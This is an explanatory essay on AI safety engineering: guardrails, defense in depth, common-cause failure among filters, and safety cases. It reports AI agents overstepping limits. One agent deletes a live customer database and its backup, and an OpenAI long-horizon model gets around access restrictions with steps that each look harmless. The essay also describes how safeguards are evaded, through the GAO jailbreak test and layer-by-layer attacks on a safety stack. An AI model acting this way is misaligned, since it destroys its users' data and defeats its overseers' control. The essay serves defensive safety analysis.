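Much of what AI companies call safety work is alignment, or getting a model to behave in line with human intentions and values. Khlaaf objected in 2023 that this confuses system requirements with safety requirements, which engineers keep separate. A system requirement states what a system should do for the people who want it, while a safety requirement limits the harm it may do, including harm it does while working as intended.

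She illustrates the difference with a self-driving car whose system requirement is to get into the appropriate lane for an upcoming turn. The car can meet that requirement and still cause a crash while changing lanes, so the related safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

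Khlaaf classes alignment as a system requirement because it concerns what people want from the system. Suppose a hospital asks a model to summarize patients' notes in under fifty words, and the model leaves out a drug allergy to stay within the limit. The model has done what the hospital asked, but the word limit has created a hazard, as have doctors who no longer read the full notes. Somebody would have to study how the ward works to find that hazard.

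Her objection is weaker against training meant to prevent a specific harm. Training a model to refuse to help with nerve agents has much the same aim as the rule about lane boundaries, because it limits what the system may do to other people, whatever the user wants. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment researchers must provide evidence that hazardous behaviours are absent even when someone tries to provoke them, and it compares this task to safety-critical engineering. By that standard, if a model scores 99.9% on a benchmark, the 0.1% of cases it failed are more informative than the score.

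Khlaaf partly anticipated this reply. She wrote that even if a developer specifies a model's values to prevent harm, the model still needs a risk assessment and additional oversight, because systems that meet well-intentioned specifications can cause harms nobody has explored. Steering a model can therefore be a safeguard, perhaps a good one, but it does not identify the hazards the developer has overlooked or measure the remaining risk.

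Khlaaf later worked with Myers West to extend the objection to tests of dangerous capabilities. These tests examine how people might misuse a model in general, or what a model might do if it acted on its own. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that these are not hazards of a particular system in a particular setting. They add that misuse is an old concern, familiar from nuclear proliferation and cybercrime.

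Whether misuse is a safety problem depends partly on how safety is defined. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits AI safety to unintended harm, which would leave deliberate misuse to security specialists. In 2023, Khlaaf instead defined safety as protecting the world from the system, and security as protecting the system from the world. If a chatbot tells a poisoner how to make a toxin, the danger is to the world, so by her own distinction it belongs to safety. People have misused earlier technologies too, but that does not make the chatbot's answer less of a hazard.

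Her point about context is stronger. The risk from a model that can provide information about toxins depends on who can use it, what safeguards they would have to get past, and what else they would need besides information. A capability test gives the developer only one of the facts it needs for a hazard analysis.

Some researchers have begun to apply established system-safety methods to loss of control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a hypothetical AI company that uses AI agents to write code. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. Many of the problems it identifies lie outside the model. For example, a monitoring team could take the right action too late to have any effect. *STAMP/STPA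 Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also identifies timing as a particular difficulty, because AI can act much faster than its human supervisors.

This work supports the reply that loss of control is a hazard. It also weakens Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harms from autonomous AI, since Carlucci and colleagues could use its methods with some adaptation. But it supports Dobbe and Khlaaf too, because the researchers found these problems by looking beyond the model. The size of the risk remains unknown. The researchers had only public information, and they saw no sound way to calculate a probability, partly because no catastrophe of this kind has ever happened.

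A developer that sells access to a model can't analyse every system its customers will build with it. It could instead report how the model behaved under stated conditions, just as a valve maker can publish how often its valves stick without claiming that anyone's chemical plant is safe. The developer could then leave claims of safety to whoever has analysed the hospital or bank where the model will be used. A company still has to analyse its own chatbot, because it decides who may use the product, for what, and with which safeguards.

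## Guardrails

AI companies usually call such safeguards "guardrails". The word comes from the barriers on stairs, raised platforms and roads, which have to meet a standard.

### What a physical guardrail guarantees

US workplace regulations, published on the government's eCFR site, require a guardrail to withstand a downward or outward force of at least 200 pounds (890 newtons) applied within two inches of its top edge, at any point along the rail. Upright bars such as balusters can be no more than 19 inches apart. The builder knows where the drop is and can calculate whether the rail will hold, and an inspector can test it without knowing anything about the builder.

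People can also see when a guardrail has failed, and can usually tell from the damage where it gave way, as the British digital agency dxw points out in *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* (2026).

*Guardrail Basics*, from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), explains that road guardrails shield drivers who have left the road and can make crashes less severe, but "cannot completely protect drivers in every situation". A vehicle's size, speed and orientation all affect the result. FHWA therefore wants agencies to monitor guardrail hardware on real roads, in addition to crash tests. It cites a 2003 report on how the end sections of barriers had performed in three states.

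### What the word covers in AI

Four kinds of AI guardrail, all meant to limit a model's inputs, outputs or actions, are common:

- Safety training adjusts the model itself so that it tends to refuse certain requests.
- System instructions are text that the developer puts in front of every conversation, telling the model how to behave.
- Input and output filters are separate programs that check a request before the model receives it, or a reply before the user does.
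- Permission limits restrict what an agent, a model that can operate other software, is able to open, change or spend.

Some writers use the word more broadly. *AI Guardrails Demystified*, from the security blog appsecthings, includes controls on design, data and organizational processes. It compares the word to "web application firewall" ten or fifteen years ago, when everybody thought they needed one without being sure what it was. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has a section headed "AI Guardrails" in an account of its own use of AI. The section sets rules for staff, who must review AI-generated content and check that it rests on verifiable sources before using it in an audit.

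In politics, "guardrails" can mean almost any kind of regulation. *Leashes Not Guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies the word to Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, proposed bans on facial recognition, and the European Union's rule on the statistical properties of training data. The paper treats guardrails as rules that tell developers exactly what to do, and favors a looser approach, which it compares to a leash.

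A company that says its product "has guardrails" may mean that it has built a carefully tested system of permissions, or only that it has written instructions asking the model to be careful.

### Why the metaphor misleads

Coglianese and Crum find guardrails too rigid. John McDermid, Kester Clegg, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli, safety researchers at the University of York, argue nearly the opposite, that AI guardrails are less firm than the word suggests because nobody knows where the edge lies or can calculate the barrier's strength, and the barrier does not stop people who intend to get past it.

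The danger of a chatbot's answer depends on who is asking and what they do next, whereas a guardrail on a platform marks an edge that is in the same place for everyone. A question about the fatal dose of a medicine might come from a nurse or from someone who is thinking of suicide. Filters work best with clear, predefined categories, according to *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. Misleading advice, or a decision with biased effects, can look completely normal, so a filter may miss it.

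The strength of an AI guardrail is also harder to state than that of a physical one. Engineers measure the load on a rail in pounds or newtons, but there is no equivalent unit for prompts. A developer can report that a filter blocked 99% of its test prompts, but that figure applies only to those prompts. The workplace rule requires a rail to be strong at any point along its length. The equivalent for a filter would be to withstand any wording, which nobody can test.

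A 99% success rate would also be weaker than it sounds. If the guardrail had a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. A person who learns from each refusal will have a higher chance of getting through, while a developer that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests may never allow 100 attempts.

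A guardrail on a clifftop path protects walkers who stumble, but anyone can climb over it. The metaphor is quite accurate in this respect, because a chatbot's guardrails also work best for someone who strays into a dangerous subject out of curiosity. The complaint that people can deliberately get past them matters more when a company offers them as an answer to worries about terrorists and fraudsters.

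### Extrinsic and intrinsic controls

McDermid and colleagues distinguish extrinsic controls, which sit outside the model and restrict what it can receive or do, from intrinsic controls, which change how the model behaves. Their examples include a drone's stall limit and sepsis treatment.

A fixed-wing drone stalls when its wings no longer produce enough lift. Its designers can calculate the speed at which this happens for a given weight. In a steady, level turn, the stall speed rises by a factor of 1/√(cos φ), where φ is the drone's bank angle. A drone that stalls at 15 metres per second when flying straight will stall at about 21 metres per second in a 60-degree bank. A separate limiter can continuously calculate this speed and reject any command from the AI pilot that would take the drone below it. Its engineers don't need to know why the AI gave the command. The limiter deserves the name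 "guardrail" because the minimum safe speed is known and engineers can check the limiter against it.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has no such edge. Doctors often treat it with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and they normally change the dose gradually because a sudden jump can harm the patient. A model whose recommendations are based only on the patient's current condition may recommend such a jump. An outside limiter could cap the change, but it might also block a large dose that a patient in crisis needs. Developers can instead retrain the model with a penalty for abrupt changes, so that it learns to recommend smoother treatment. They then need evidence that it does so for patients unlike those in its training data, because an intrinsic control depends on what the model has learned.

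### Ranking AI guardrails

McDermid and colleagues also arrange controls in a five-step hierarchy. The American military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, has five steps too, and both Beedle's tank and the common AI guardrails fit into them:

| Step, in order of preference | On Beedle's tank | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a design that eliminates the hazard | A pump too weak to burst the tank | An agent with no connection to live data |
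| 2. Alter the design to reduce the risk | A smaller tank, which would release less liquid | Safety training; removing dangerous material from training data |
| 3. Add engineered safety devices | The relief valve and the trip | Permission limits; input and output filters |
| 4. Add warning devices | The pressure alarm | Monitoring that alerts staff |
| 5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Instructions for filling the tank by hand | System instructions; usage rules; human review |

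System instructions belong at the bottom because, like a sign on a wall, they work only if they are followed. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, describes a failure at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. An AI agent deleted a live customer database and its backup in nine seconds, although the company had deployed it in a test environment meant to be separate from its live systems. When asked for an explanation, the agent produced the sentence "I violated every principle I was given". Running the agent from an account without permission to delete the database would have prevented the deletion, whatever its instructions.

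Permission limits and filters are both on the third step, but permission limits are more dependable. Ordinary software can determine exactly whether an account has the right to delete a file, while a filter has to classify text by its meaning. If the filter is the same kind of language model as the one it guards, the same wording may cause errors in both, which is a common-cause failure.

The table ranks controls by type, and safety training ranks higher than many engineers would expect because it changes the model itself instead of adding a control around it. But training a model to refuse does not necessarily remove the underlying information, so a user who gets past the refusal may still get the answer. Developers can use the hierarchy to decide which kind of control to try first, but a well-tested permission limit can still deserve more trust than refusal training.

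The makers of general chatbots can make little use of the controls at the top of the table. They could eliminate many hazards by removing most of a model's knowledge of chemistry, but students and chemists would lose a useful product. A bank has more options if its chatbot only has to answer questions about opening hours and lost cards, because the chatbot can then select from a list of approved replies.

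### The GAO test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, GAO tested how well the guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok withstood attempts to get past them. GAO reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November.

With advice from experts, investigators chose two scenarios: a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each. The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) writes in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the investigators worked undercover, using accounts any subscriber could open and posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They would stop once a chatbot had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

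All four chatbots produced such information, each in less than 12 hours. Each time, the safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but investigators got around them with what GAO calls common techniques. The investigators then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. GAO counted a plan as viable if a person could probably carry it out with the information provided.

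Some of the plans contained mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets. Brinsa notes that safety and time constraints kept GAO from checking every step.

The test was also small. *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) reports that investigators ran it once per chatbot and did not disclose which company's product gave which result, so nobody can use it to rank the companies. Four successes out of four do not mean that the techniques always work, since a method that worked half the time would succeed four times in a row in one case out of sixteen. An investigator with a working day to spend on the task may also be more skilled and more patient than the person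 they are pretending to be.

It is harder to say how much the chatbots would help a real attacker. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the chatbots compiled it in hours, when the work might otherwise have taken weeks or months. To measure the time saved, GAO would have needed a second team doing the same job without AI.

Even so, the test is good evidence for the York researchers' point about determined users. It also shows how hard it can be to tell whether an AI guardrail has worked. Brinsa reports that two companies deleted parts of the chat histories the day after testing, by which time the investigators already had the information, and that GAO could not tell whether the deletions were a safeguard or an error.

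The four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Google pointed out that the investigators had tested earlier models. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system and said it took the finding seriously. However, Mascaro reports that the company also said it could not verify GAO's results. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to make each new model safer. The improvements may be real, but someone would have to repeat the test on current models to find out whether they are enough.

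OpenAI also reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and found that three fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa, a failure rate of just under 1% per reply. But a physical guardrail with three of its 325 sections missing would fail the workplace test, and someone planning an attack needs only a few useful replies, perhaps spread over a long conversation and each fairly harmless when read alone.

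### The case for keeping the word

McDermid and colleagues advise using the word "guardrails" with outsiders, who already know it and may not know any other term for these controls. That seems sensible, because a hospital manager who hears that a chatbot has guardrails will at least understand that it has limits and that somebody tried to set them. dxw's staff disagreed about whether the metaphor helps clients understand safety or gives them a false sense of security, and it could easily do both.

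The word "guardrails" also carries less engineering authority than "safety case". Readers don't take it to mean that a chatbot has passed an engineering test, such as the 200-pound load test for physical guardrails. They may get a more general impression of solidity, and whether this misleads them depends on what the company says around the word. It is modest to claim that "guardrails make it harder to get bomb-making instructions", but GAO's result contradicts the stronger claim that "our guardrails prevent misuse".

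Guardrails do stop some people. GAO's investigators began with prewritten prompts from published sources, including academic studies, and these failed on all four chatbots. Someone who is curious or acting on impulse may well give up at that point. In a separate test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, eight out of ten chatbots helped users posing as teenagers to plan attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. The difference between chatbots suggests that some companies could improve their safeguards with methods that already exist.

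Blocking a prompt does not necessarily prevent an injury, however. Some of the people a chatbot refuses will find the information elsewhere, and most of those it refuses were probably never going to hurt anyone. Others may never ask because they expect a refusal, and they will not appear in the company's records. Highway engineers have a similar problem with drivers who hit a barrier and drive home, but they can compare crashes on roads with and without barriers. AI companies could try something comparable by tracking, for instance, whether a user who is refused soon gets the answer by asking another way.

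The word "guardrails" is rarely specific enough for someone deciding whether to rely on a product. A customer cannot check the claim "The agent has strong guardrails." A more useful claim is "The agent can read the customer database but has no account that can change it," because it specifies the control and the limit, which the customer's own engineers can test.

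## Safety stacks and defense in depth

Even a well-chosen guardrail will sometimes fail, so AI companies use several together and call the result a safety stack or defense in depth. The second term comes from engineering, where it means protective layers arranged so that one failure does not defeat them all. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it draws on the layered approaches of aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles, and stacks its defenses so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". Its layers include training a model to resist manipulation, monitoring the model after release, and information security.

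The nuclear industry's version of that sentence adds the condition that the layers be independent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes the industry's international safety standards, calls for "consecutive and independent levels of protection that would have to fail" before anyone comes to harm. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) repeats this principle for a new generation of small reactors. OpenAI's passage does not mention independence, though its description of each safeguard as having "unique strengths and gaps" comes close. The omission matters because layers that tend to fail together protect people much less than layers that fail independently.

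### Five levels in a nuclear plant

The standard account of the nuclear approach is the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), which sets out five levels:

| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design; high quality in construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems |
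| 3 | Control the accidents that the plant's designers planned for | Engineered safety features; accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Additional equipment; accident management |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a significant release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant |

Each level exists in case the one before it fails. By level 5, radioactive material has already escaped, and the task is to protect the people who live nearby. Most layers in an AI safety stack belong to the upper part of this table, because they try to stop a harmful output from reaching anyone. A few come later, such as the invisible watermark OpenAI puts in the pictures its image generator makes, which may help people recognize a fake after it has spread.

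Early versions of defense in depth in the nuclear industry had only three levels. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, the industry paid more attention to severe accidents, human error and emergency planning.

The IAEA calls the independence of the levels of defense "a key element". It worries mainly about events such as fires, floods and earthquakes, which can cause an accident and also disable the equipment for dealing with it. This happened at Fukushima in 2011, when an earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. Designers protect against fire by putting redundant safety systems in physically separate zones.

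Full independence is not always possible. If the steel vessel around a reactor core suddenly burst, engineers could not rely on a separate level of defense, so they choose its materials carefully, inspect it regularly and design it with extra margin. A later IAEA technical document quotes a design rule that the levels must be independent "as far as practicable". According to the document, the system that shuts down the chain reaction serves both level 2 and level 3 in most reactors.

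Nuclear practice allows two layers of defense to share a component, so an AI company doesn't depart from it merely by doing the same. But a nuclear designer would have to find the shared component, work out what happens when it fails, and make it reliable enough for both jobs.

Under the IAEA guidance, operators also can't use the remaining levels of defense to justify continued operation when one is missing. An AI company that applied this guidance would decide in advance which safeguards must be working before it lets anyone use a model.

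### What counts as a separate layer

The process industries have a stricter way of deciding which safeguards count. In a layer of protection analysis, like Beedle's for the tank, an analyst may include a safeguard's failure rate in the multiplication only if the safeguard qualifies as an independent protection layer. It usually has to meet four tests:

- It is specific, meaning that it can prevent or limit the particular accident under study.
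- It is independent of whatever started the accident and of the other layers the analyst has counted.
- It is dependable, which by a common convention means that it works on at least nine demands out of ten.
- It is auditable, so that someone can inspect and test it and check the records.

The alarm on Beedle's tank failed the independence test because it shared a control system with the level controller. It therefore received no credit as protection against controller failures.

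This rule is harsh, since the alarm would probably have worked in some of those cases. It is useful because people who want a project approved have a reason to count every safeguard they can think of, and the rule requires them to show that a layer is separate before they count it.

### When failure rates multiply

Suppose one layer misses a fraction p₁ of dangerous events and another misses p₂. If the misses are independent, the fraction that gets past both is:

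P(both miss) = p₁ × p₂

If layers fail independently, two that each miss one event in ten will together miss one in a hundred, and three will miss one in a thousand. Layering is attractive because several mediocre safeguards seem to combine into an excellent one.

In general, though, the formula is:

P(both miss) = p₁ × P(second layer misses, given that the first has missed)

The last term may be much larger than p₂. If the second layer misses everything the first one misses, the term equals 1 and the second layer adds no protection.

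Having four engines protects a plane against a fault in one of them, such as a broken fuel pump, but not against something that affects all four. If each engine failed on one flight in 100,000, and the failures were independent, a four-engine plane would lose all its engines about once in 10²⁰ flights. But in 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four over Indonesia because it had flown into a cloud of volcanic ash. The crew restarted them and landed.

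Engineers call this common-cause failure, the failure of several safeguards together for one shared reason. The simplest way to model it is with a beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from causes which also disable its twin. For two identical valves, each of which fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance that both fail is roughly:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The second term is the probability that both valves fail independently. If p is 0.01 and β is zero, both valves fail once in 10,000 demands. If β is 10%, the probability is 0.001 + 0.000081, so both fail about once in 925 demands, nearly eleven times as often.

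A third identical valve would remove almost all of the second term, but it would not reduce the 0.001 if the shared cause disables all three. From then on, an engineer gains more by lowering β than by adding valves. To lower it, she might buy the second valve from another manufacturer, have a different crew maintain it, or choose a device that works on another principle.

### The Images 2.0 figures

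OpenAI has published enough data on one product, the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0, for outsiders to check whether its safety layers fail independently. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a text classifier first decides whether to refuse a request. A separate "safety reasoning model" then checks the text and any pictures going into the generator, and the same model checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

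To test the stack, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce images that violate its policies on violence, sexual content and other subjects. It generated 3,112 images in the standard mode, which it calls instant. An AI grader judged each image ten times, and by consensus 685 violated the policies. OpenAI then measured how many of these the prompt layer and the image layer would each have caught. It did the same for thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before generating an image.

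The misses follow by subtraction, and multiplying the two layers' miss rates gives the number that independence would predict:

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Missed by the image layer | 87 (12.7%) | 107 (23.1%) |
| Missed by the prompt layer | 156 (22.8%) | 242 (52.2%) |
| Missed by both, if independent | 20 (2.9%) | 56 (12.0%) |
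| Missed by both, as measured | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In instant mode, 27 images got past both layers, about a third more than the 20 expected if the layers failed independently. The prompt layer missed 22% of the images that the image layer caught, but 31% of the images that the image layer missed, which only the prompt layer could have stopped.

The dependence is mild, and the evidence for it is not strong. If the layers were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 5 to 7% of the time, depending on the statistical test. In a simple model that would explain the gap, about 10 of the 685 images have some quality that defeats both layers, and the layers fail independently on the rest. About 27 images would then get through, 17 of them by coincidence.

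In thinking mode, the prompt layer misses more than half of violating images and the image layer misses nearly a quarter. The layers are very close to independent, but one violating image in eight still gets through both. Independence is therefore not enough to make a stack good, because the product of two high miss rates is still high.

Thinking mode also has something like a third layer: OpenAI trained the model to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures. Only 6.7% of the images it generated violated the policies, compared with 22.0% in instant mode. If the filters had caught the same share of violating images as in instant mode, about 18 of the 6,944 images would have violated the policies and got through, but 58 did. That is 0.84% of all images, against 0.87% in instant mode, so nearly all the benefit of the lower violation rate disappeared.

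The most likely explanation is that the model and the filters are good at spotting the same requests. When the model handles the obvious ones, the filters get the harder ones and miss more of them. The comparison is rough because OpenAI ran the same prompts several times in thinking mode to collect enough violating images, so a few prompts may account for many of the misses. Still, anyone who had measured each of the three layers separately and multiplied their miss rates would have expected a much safer product.

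### How 27 misses become 99.1 percent

The OpenAI system card also reports that 99.1% of the adversarial prompts in instant mode led to a safe output. This figure comes from the same 27 images:

- Share of violating images that got past both layers: 27 ÷ 685 = 3.9%
- Share of all images that were violating and got past both layers: 27 ÷ 3,112 = 0.9%

The second calculation includes 2,427 images that did not violate any policy. Without any filters, 78% of the outputs would have been safe. If the filters had missed half of the violating images, the figure would still have been 89%. A filter that blocked every image, including the harmless ones, would score 100%.

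Both percentages are correct, but the 0.9% measures how often an attempt like OpenAI's would succeed, while the 3.9% is the share of bad images that the filters miss. OpenAI published both and wrote that the combined detection rate of 96.1% best reflects how well the stack blocks bad images. Quoting only the 99.1% as evidence that the safety stack works would be misleading, because most of that figure is not due to the filters.

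### How far the SIL comparison goes

A pressure trip that failed on 3.9% of demands would fall in the range for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. One that failed on 12.5%, the stack's miss rate in thinking mode, would not qualify for any level. Each layer alone misses more than one violating image in ten, which is too many to count as an independent protection layer under the usual convention. The IAEA document gives an expected failure rate of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 demands for level 3 of a nuclear plant's defenses.

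These comparisons give a sense of scale, but the figures measure different things. OpenAI wrote the prompts itself, so they are not a sample of real user requests. Casual users may be easier to stop than the test prompts were, and determined users may be harder to stop. The figures also come from a pre-release test, whereas engineers can check a valve's estimated failure rate against the service records of valves of that type.

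The grader is another weakness because it is an AI system that may miss the same violating images as the filters. Any image they all miss would not be counted among the 685. Taking ten judgments from the same grader reduces the effect of random errors but does not correct an error it makes every time. The measurement is therefore also open to common-cause failure, and the true number of joint misses may be higher than 27.

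Filters also fail differently from valves. A worn valve might stick at random, while a prompt that gets past a filter may work repeatedly, and people can share it. Besides, a SIL applies to a function that prevents a defined accident, while a "violating image" might be anything from mild gore to a convincing fake of a politician taking a bribe.

OpenAI's next system card, the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, gives less information about the layers. It does not separate the results for the prompt layer from those for the image layer, so outsiders cannot repeat the independence calculation. It reports that the two new models showed users an unsafe image for 1.09% and 1.41% of adversarial prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same test. None of these differences is statistically significant.

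It does break the results down by subject. For sexual content, the better of the new models produced a safe image only 10% of the time, but the filters blocked almost everything else, and 0.5% of prompts ended with an unsafe image displayed. For requests about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, the model produced a safe image 87% of the time, but the filters blocked only 10% of prompts, and 2.9% ended with an unsafe image displayed. By these figures, the stack missed about one unsafe image in 170 for sexual content and more than one in five for wrongdoing. The percentages suggest that very few unsafe images were displayed, perhaps one and seven, so the ratio could easily change in another test. Still, a single figure for the whole stack can hide its weakness on a particular subject.

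Small percentages also matter more at the scale of these products. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says that people make 4 billion images a week with its tools. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those requests are harmful. If one in 100,000 would produce a violating image, and the filters missed 3.9% of those images, about 1,600 would reach users every week.

### Shared causes in AI safeguards

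The Images 2.0 stack uses the same reasoning model to check what goes into the generator and what comes out, so a harmful subject that the model does not recognize could pass both checks.

Safeguards can also fail together without sharing any component, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all dangerous requests are plain and half are disguised, and two separately built filters each miss 2% of the plain ones and 40% of the disguised ones. Each filter misses 21% of requests overall. If their misses were independent overall, 4.4% of requests would get past both. The real figure is 8%, because 16% of the disguised requests get past both.

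John Knight and Nancy Leveson found this pattern in ordinary software in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

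Language models seem to have a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the most accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. The study didn't test safety filters, so the 60% figure doesn't apply to them, but the result suggests that buying a second filter from another supplier isn't enough to make it independent of the first.

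An adversary who adapts is a harder problem, because he looks for weaknesses the layers share and can also attack the layers one at a time. A padlock with three dials has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries. McKenzie, Hollinsworth, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, used a similar method against a safety stack they had built from openly available models, with one filter on the input and another on the output. On requests for help with catastrophic misuse, the stack stopped all the earlier attacks they tried. They then developed a way past each layer in turn and combined them, and 71% of attacks succeeded.

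That stack was experimental, and a commercial one may be harder to defeat, especially if the company suspends accounts that keep probing it. The attack also works best when the attacker can tell which layer blocked a request, so a company can make it harder by giving the same response for every layer. The drawback is that honest users won't learn what was wrong with their question.

Nuclear security, which protects plants from thieves and saboteurs, may be a better comparison for AI safety stacks than nuclear safety. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that a site's physical barriers are not independent layers, because they only detect or delay an intruder until somebody responds. If the guards never come, a second fence only makes the break-in take longer. Similarly, a monitoring alert in an AI stack protects no one unless a person or program acts on it in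 time.

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledged the problem of adaptive attackers and wrote that it was taking a more conservative approach while it strengthened the system against them. It also wrote that its new cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. That may be a real improvement, but the number of blocked requests also rises when a filter is merely stricter. A miss rate would be more informative, preferably one measured against attackers who had time to study the safeguards.

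More capable models could also cause several layers to fail together. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that a sudden jump in capability could stop several safety methods from working just when failures become more dangerous. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's statement of principles was mostly very good, but he objected to its assumption that AI will improve without such jumps. If he is right, the beta factor (β) measured on today's model may be too low for the next one. Nobody can test this directly before the next model exists, which is a reason to measure the layers together again for every release.

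Companies can still do a good deal to keep a single cause from defeating several safeguards. The most promising step is to combine safeguards that work on different principles, such as language-model filters and permission limits, because a prompt that gets past the filters can't change what an agent's account is allowed to do.

### The July 2026 pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a failure of the company's own safety layers. During limited internal use, a model built to work independently for long periods got around restrictions on what it was allowed to access and do. Tests before deployment had not revealed this behavior, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

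Its explanation illustrates a common cause. Many of the existing safeguards examined one action at a time, so they could catch a dangerous plan only if one of its actions looked dangerous by itself. The model could get past them with a series of steps that each seemed acceptable. Another check of the same kind would have added little protection, just as a third identical valve adds little, because it would share the same weakness.

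OpenAI writes that it then rebuilt its safeguards "around defense in depth and trajectory-level monitoring". It made four changes:

1. It turned the failures into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
3. It built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.
4. It gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing and more control over it.

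The monitor matters most for independence because it looks for something the older checks could not detect. The company does not say whether the monitor is built on the same kind of model as the one it watches. If it is, the two may miss the same things. The user decides whether to continue after an alarm, and users who have seen many false alarms may stop reading the alarms carefully.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity, but it published no counts. OpenAI notes that replays do not always reproduce the original behavior. A test built from past failures also can't show how the safeguards will handle new ones. The severity ratings may also be too low. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop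 every process it could, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. A safety engineer would normally record that as a near miss and rate it by the damage it could have done.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. Much of this resembles defense in depth as safety engineers practice it. When a layer proved inadequate, the company stopped using the system, as the IAEA's guidance would require of a reactor. It then looked for the reason, changed the design and tested it again before resuming. It also publicly disclosed an internal failure that outsiders might never have discovered. But OpenAI alone decided that the new safeguards were good enough, and it did not publish the standard they had to meet.

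## Safety cases

In industries that use safety cases, a single document describes a system's safeguards, the standard they have to meet, and the reasons for believing that they meet it.

### What a safety case contains

Engineers usually build a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false. Evidence consists of facts that people can trust, such as test results, and an argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. A test result supports a claim about real use only if the test resembled real use, so the safety case needs an argument for why it did. The argument is the easiest part to leave out, because a good test result seems to need no explanation.

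A claim also needs a context, meaning the version of the system, who will use it and where. Whoever writes the case should look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. They either answer each one or record it as a known weakness.

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI tool that summarizes patients' notes, and worries that a doctor who relies on a summary will prescribe a drug to which the patient is allergic. A very short safety case might run:

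- Claim: The tool leads to this mistake in no more than one prescription in 100,000.
- Context: Version 4 of the tool, on the adult wards of one hospital, where doctors read the summary before they prescribe.
- Argument: Ordinary software copies the allergy list from the patient's record to the top of each summary, so doctors see every allergy even if the language model omits it.
- Evidence: In a test on 20,000 old records, the software copied every list correctly.

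A reviewer then points out a defeater. Some allergies appear only in doctors' free-text notes, which the software doesn't copy. The hospital checks a sample and finds that 1.2% of its prescriptions are for patients with such an allergy. If one in 100 of those prescriptions is for the wrong drug, the mistake will occur in 0.012 × 0.01 = 0.00012 of all prescriptions, or 12 in 100,000. The claim is therefore false, even though the test result is still correct.

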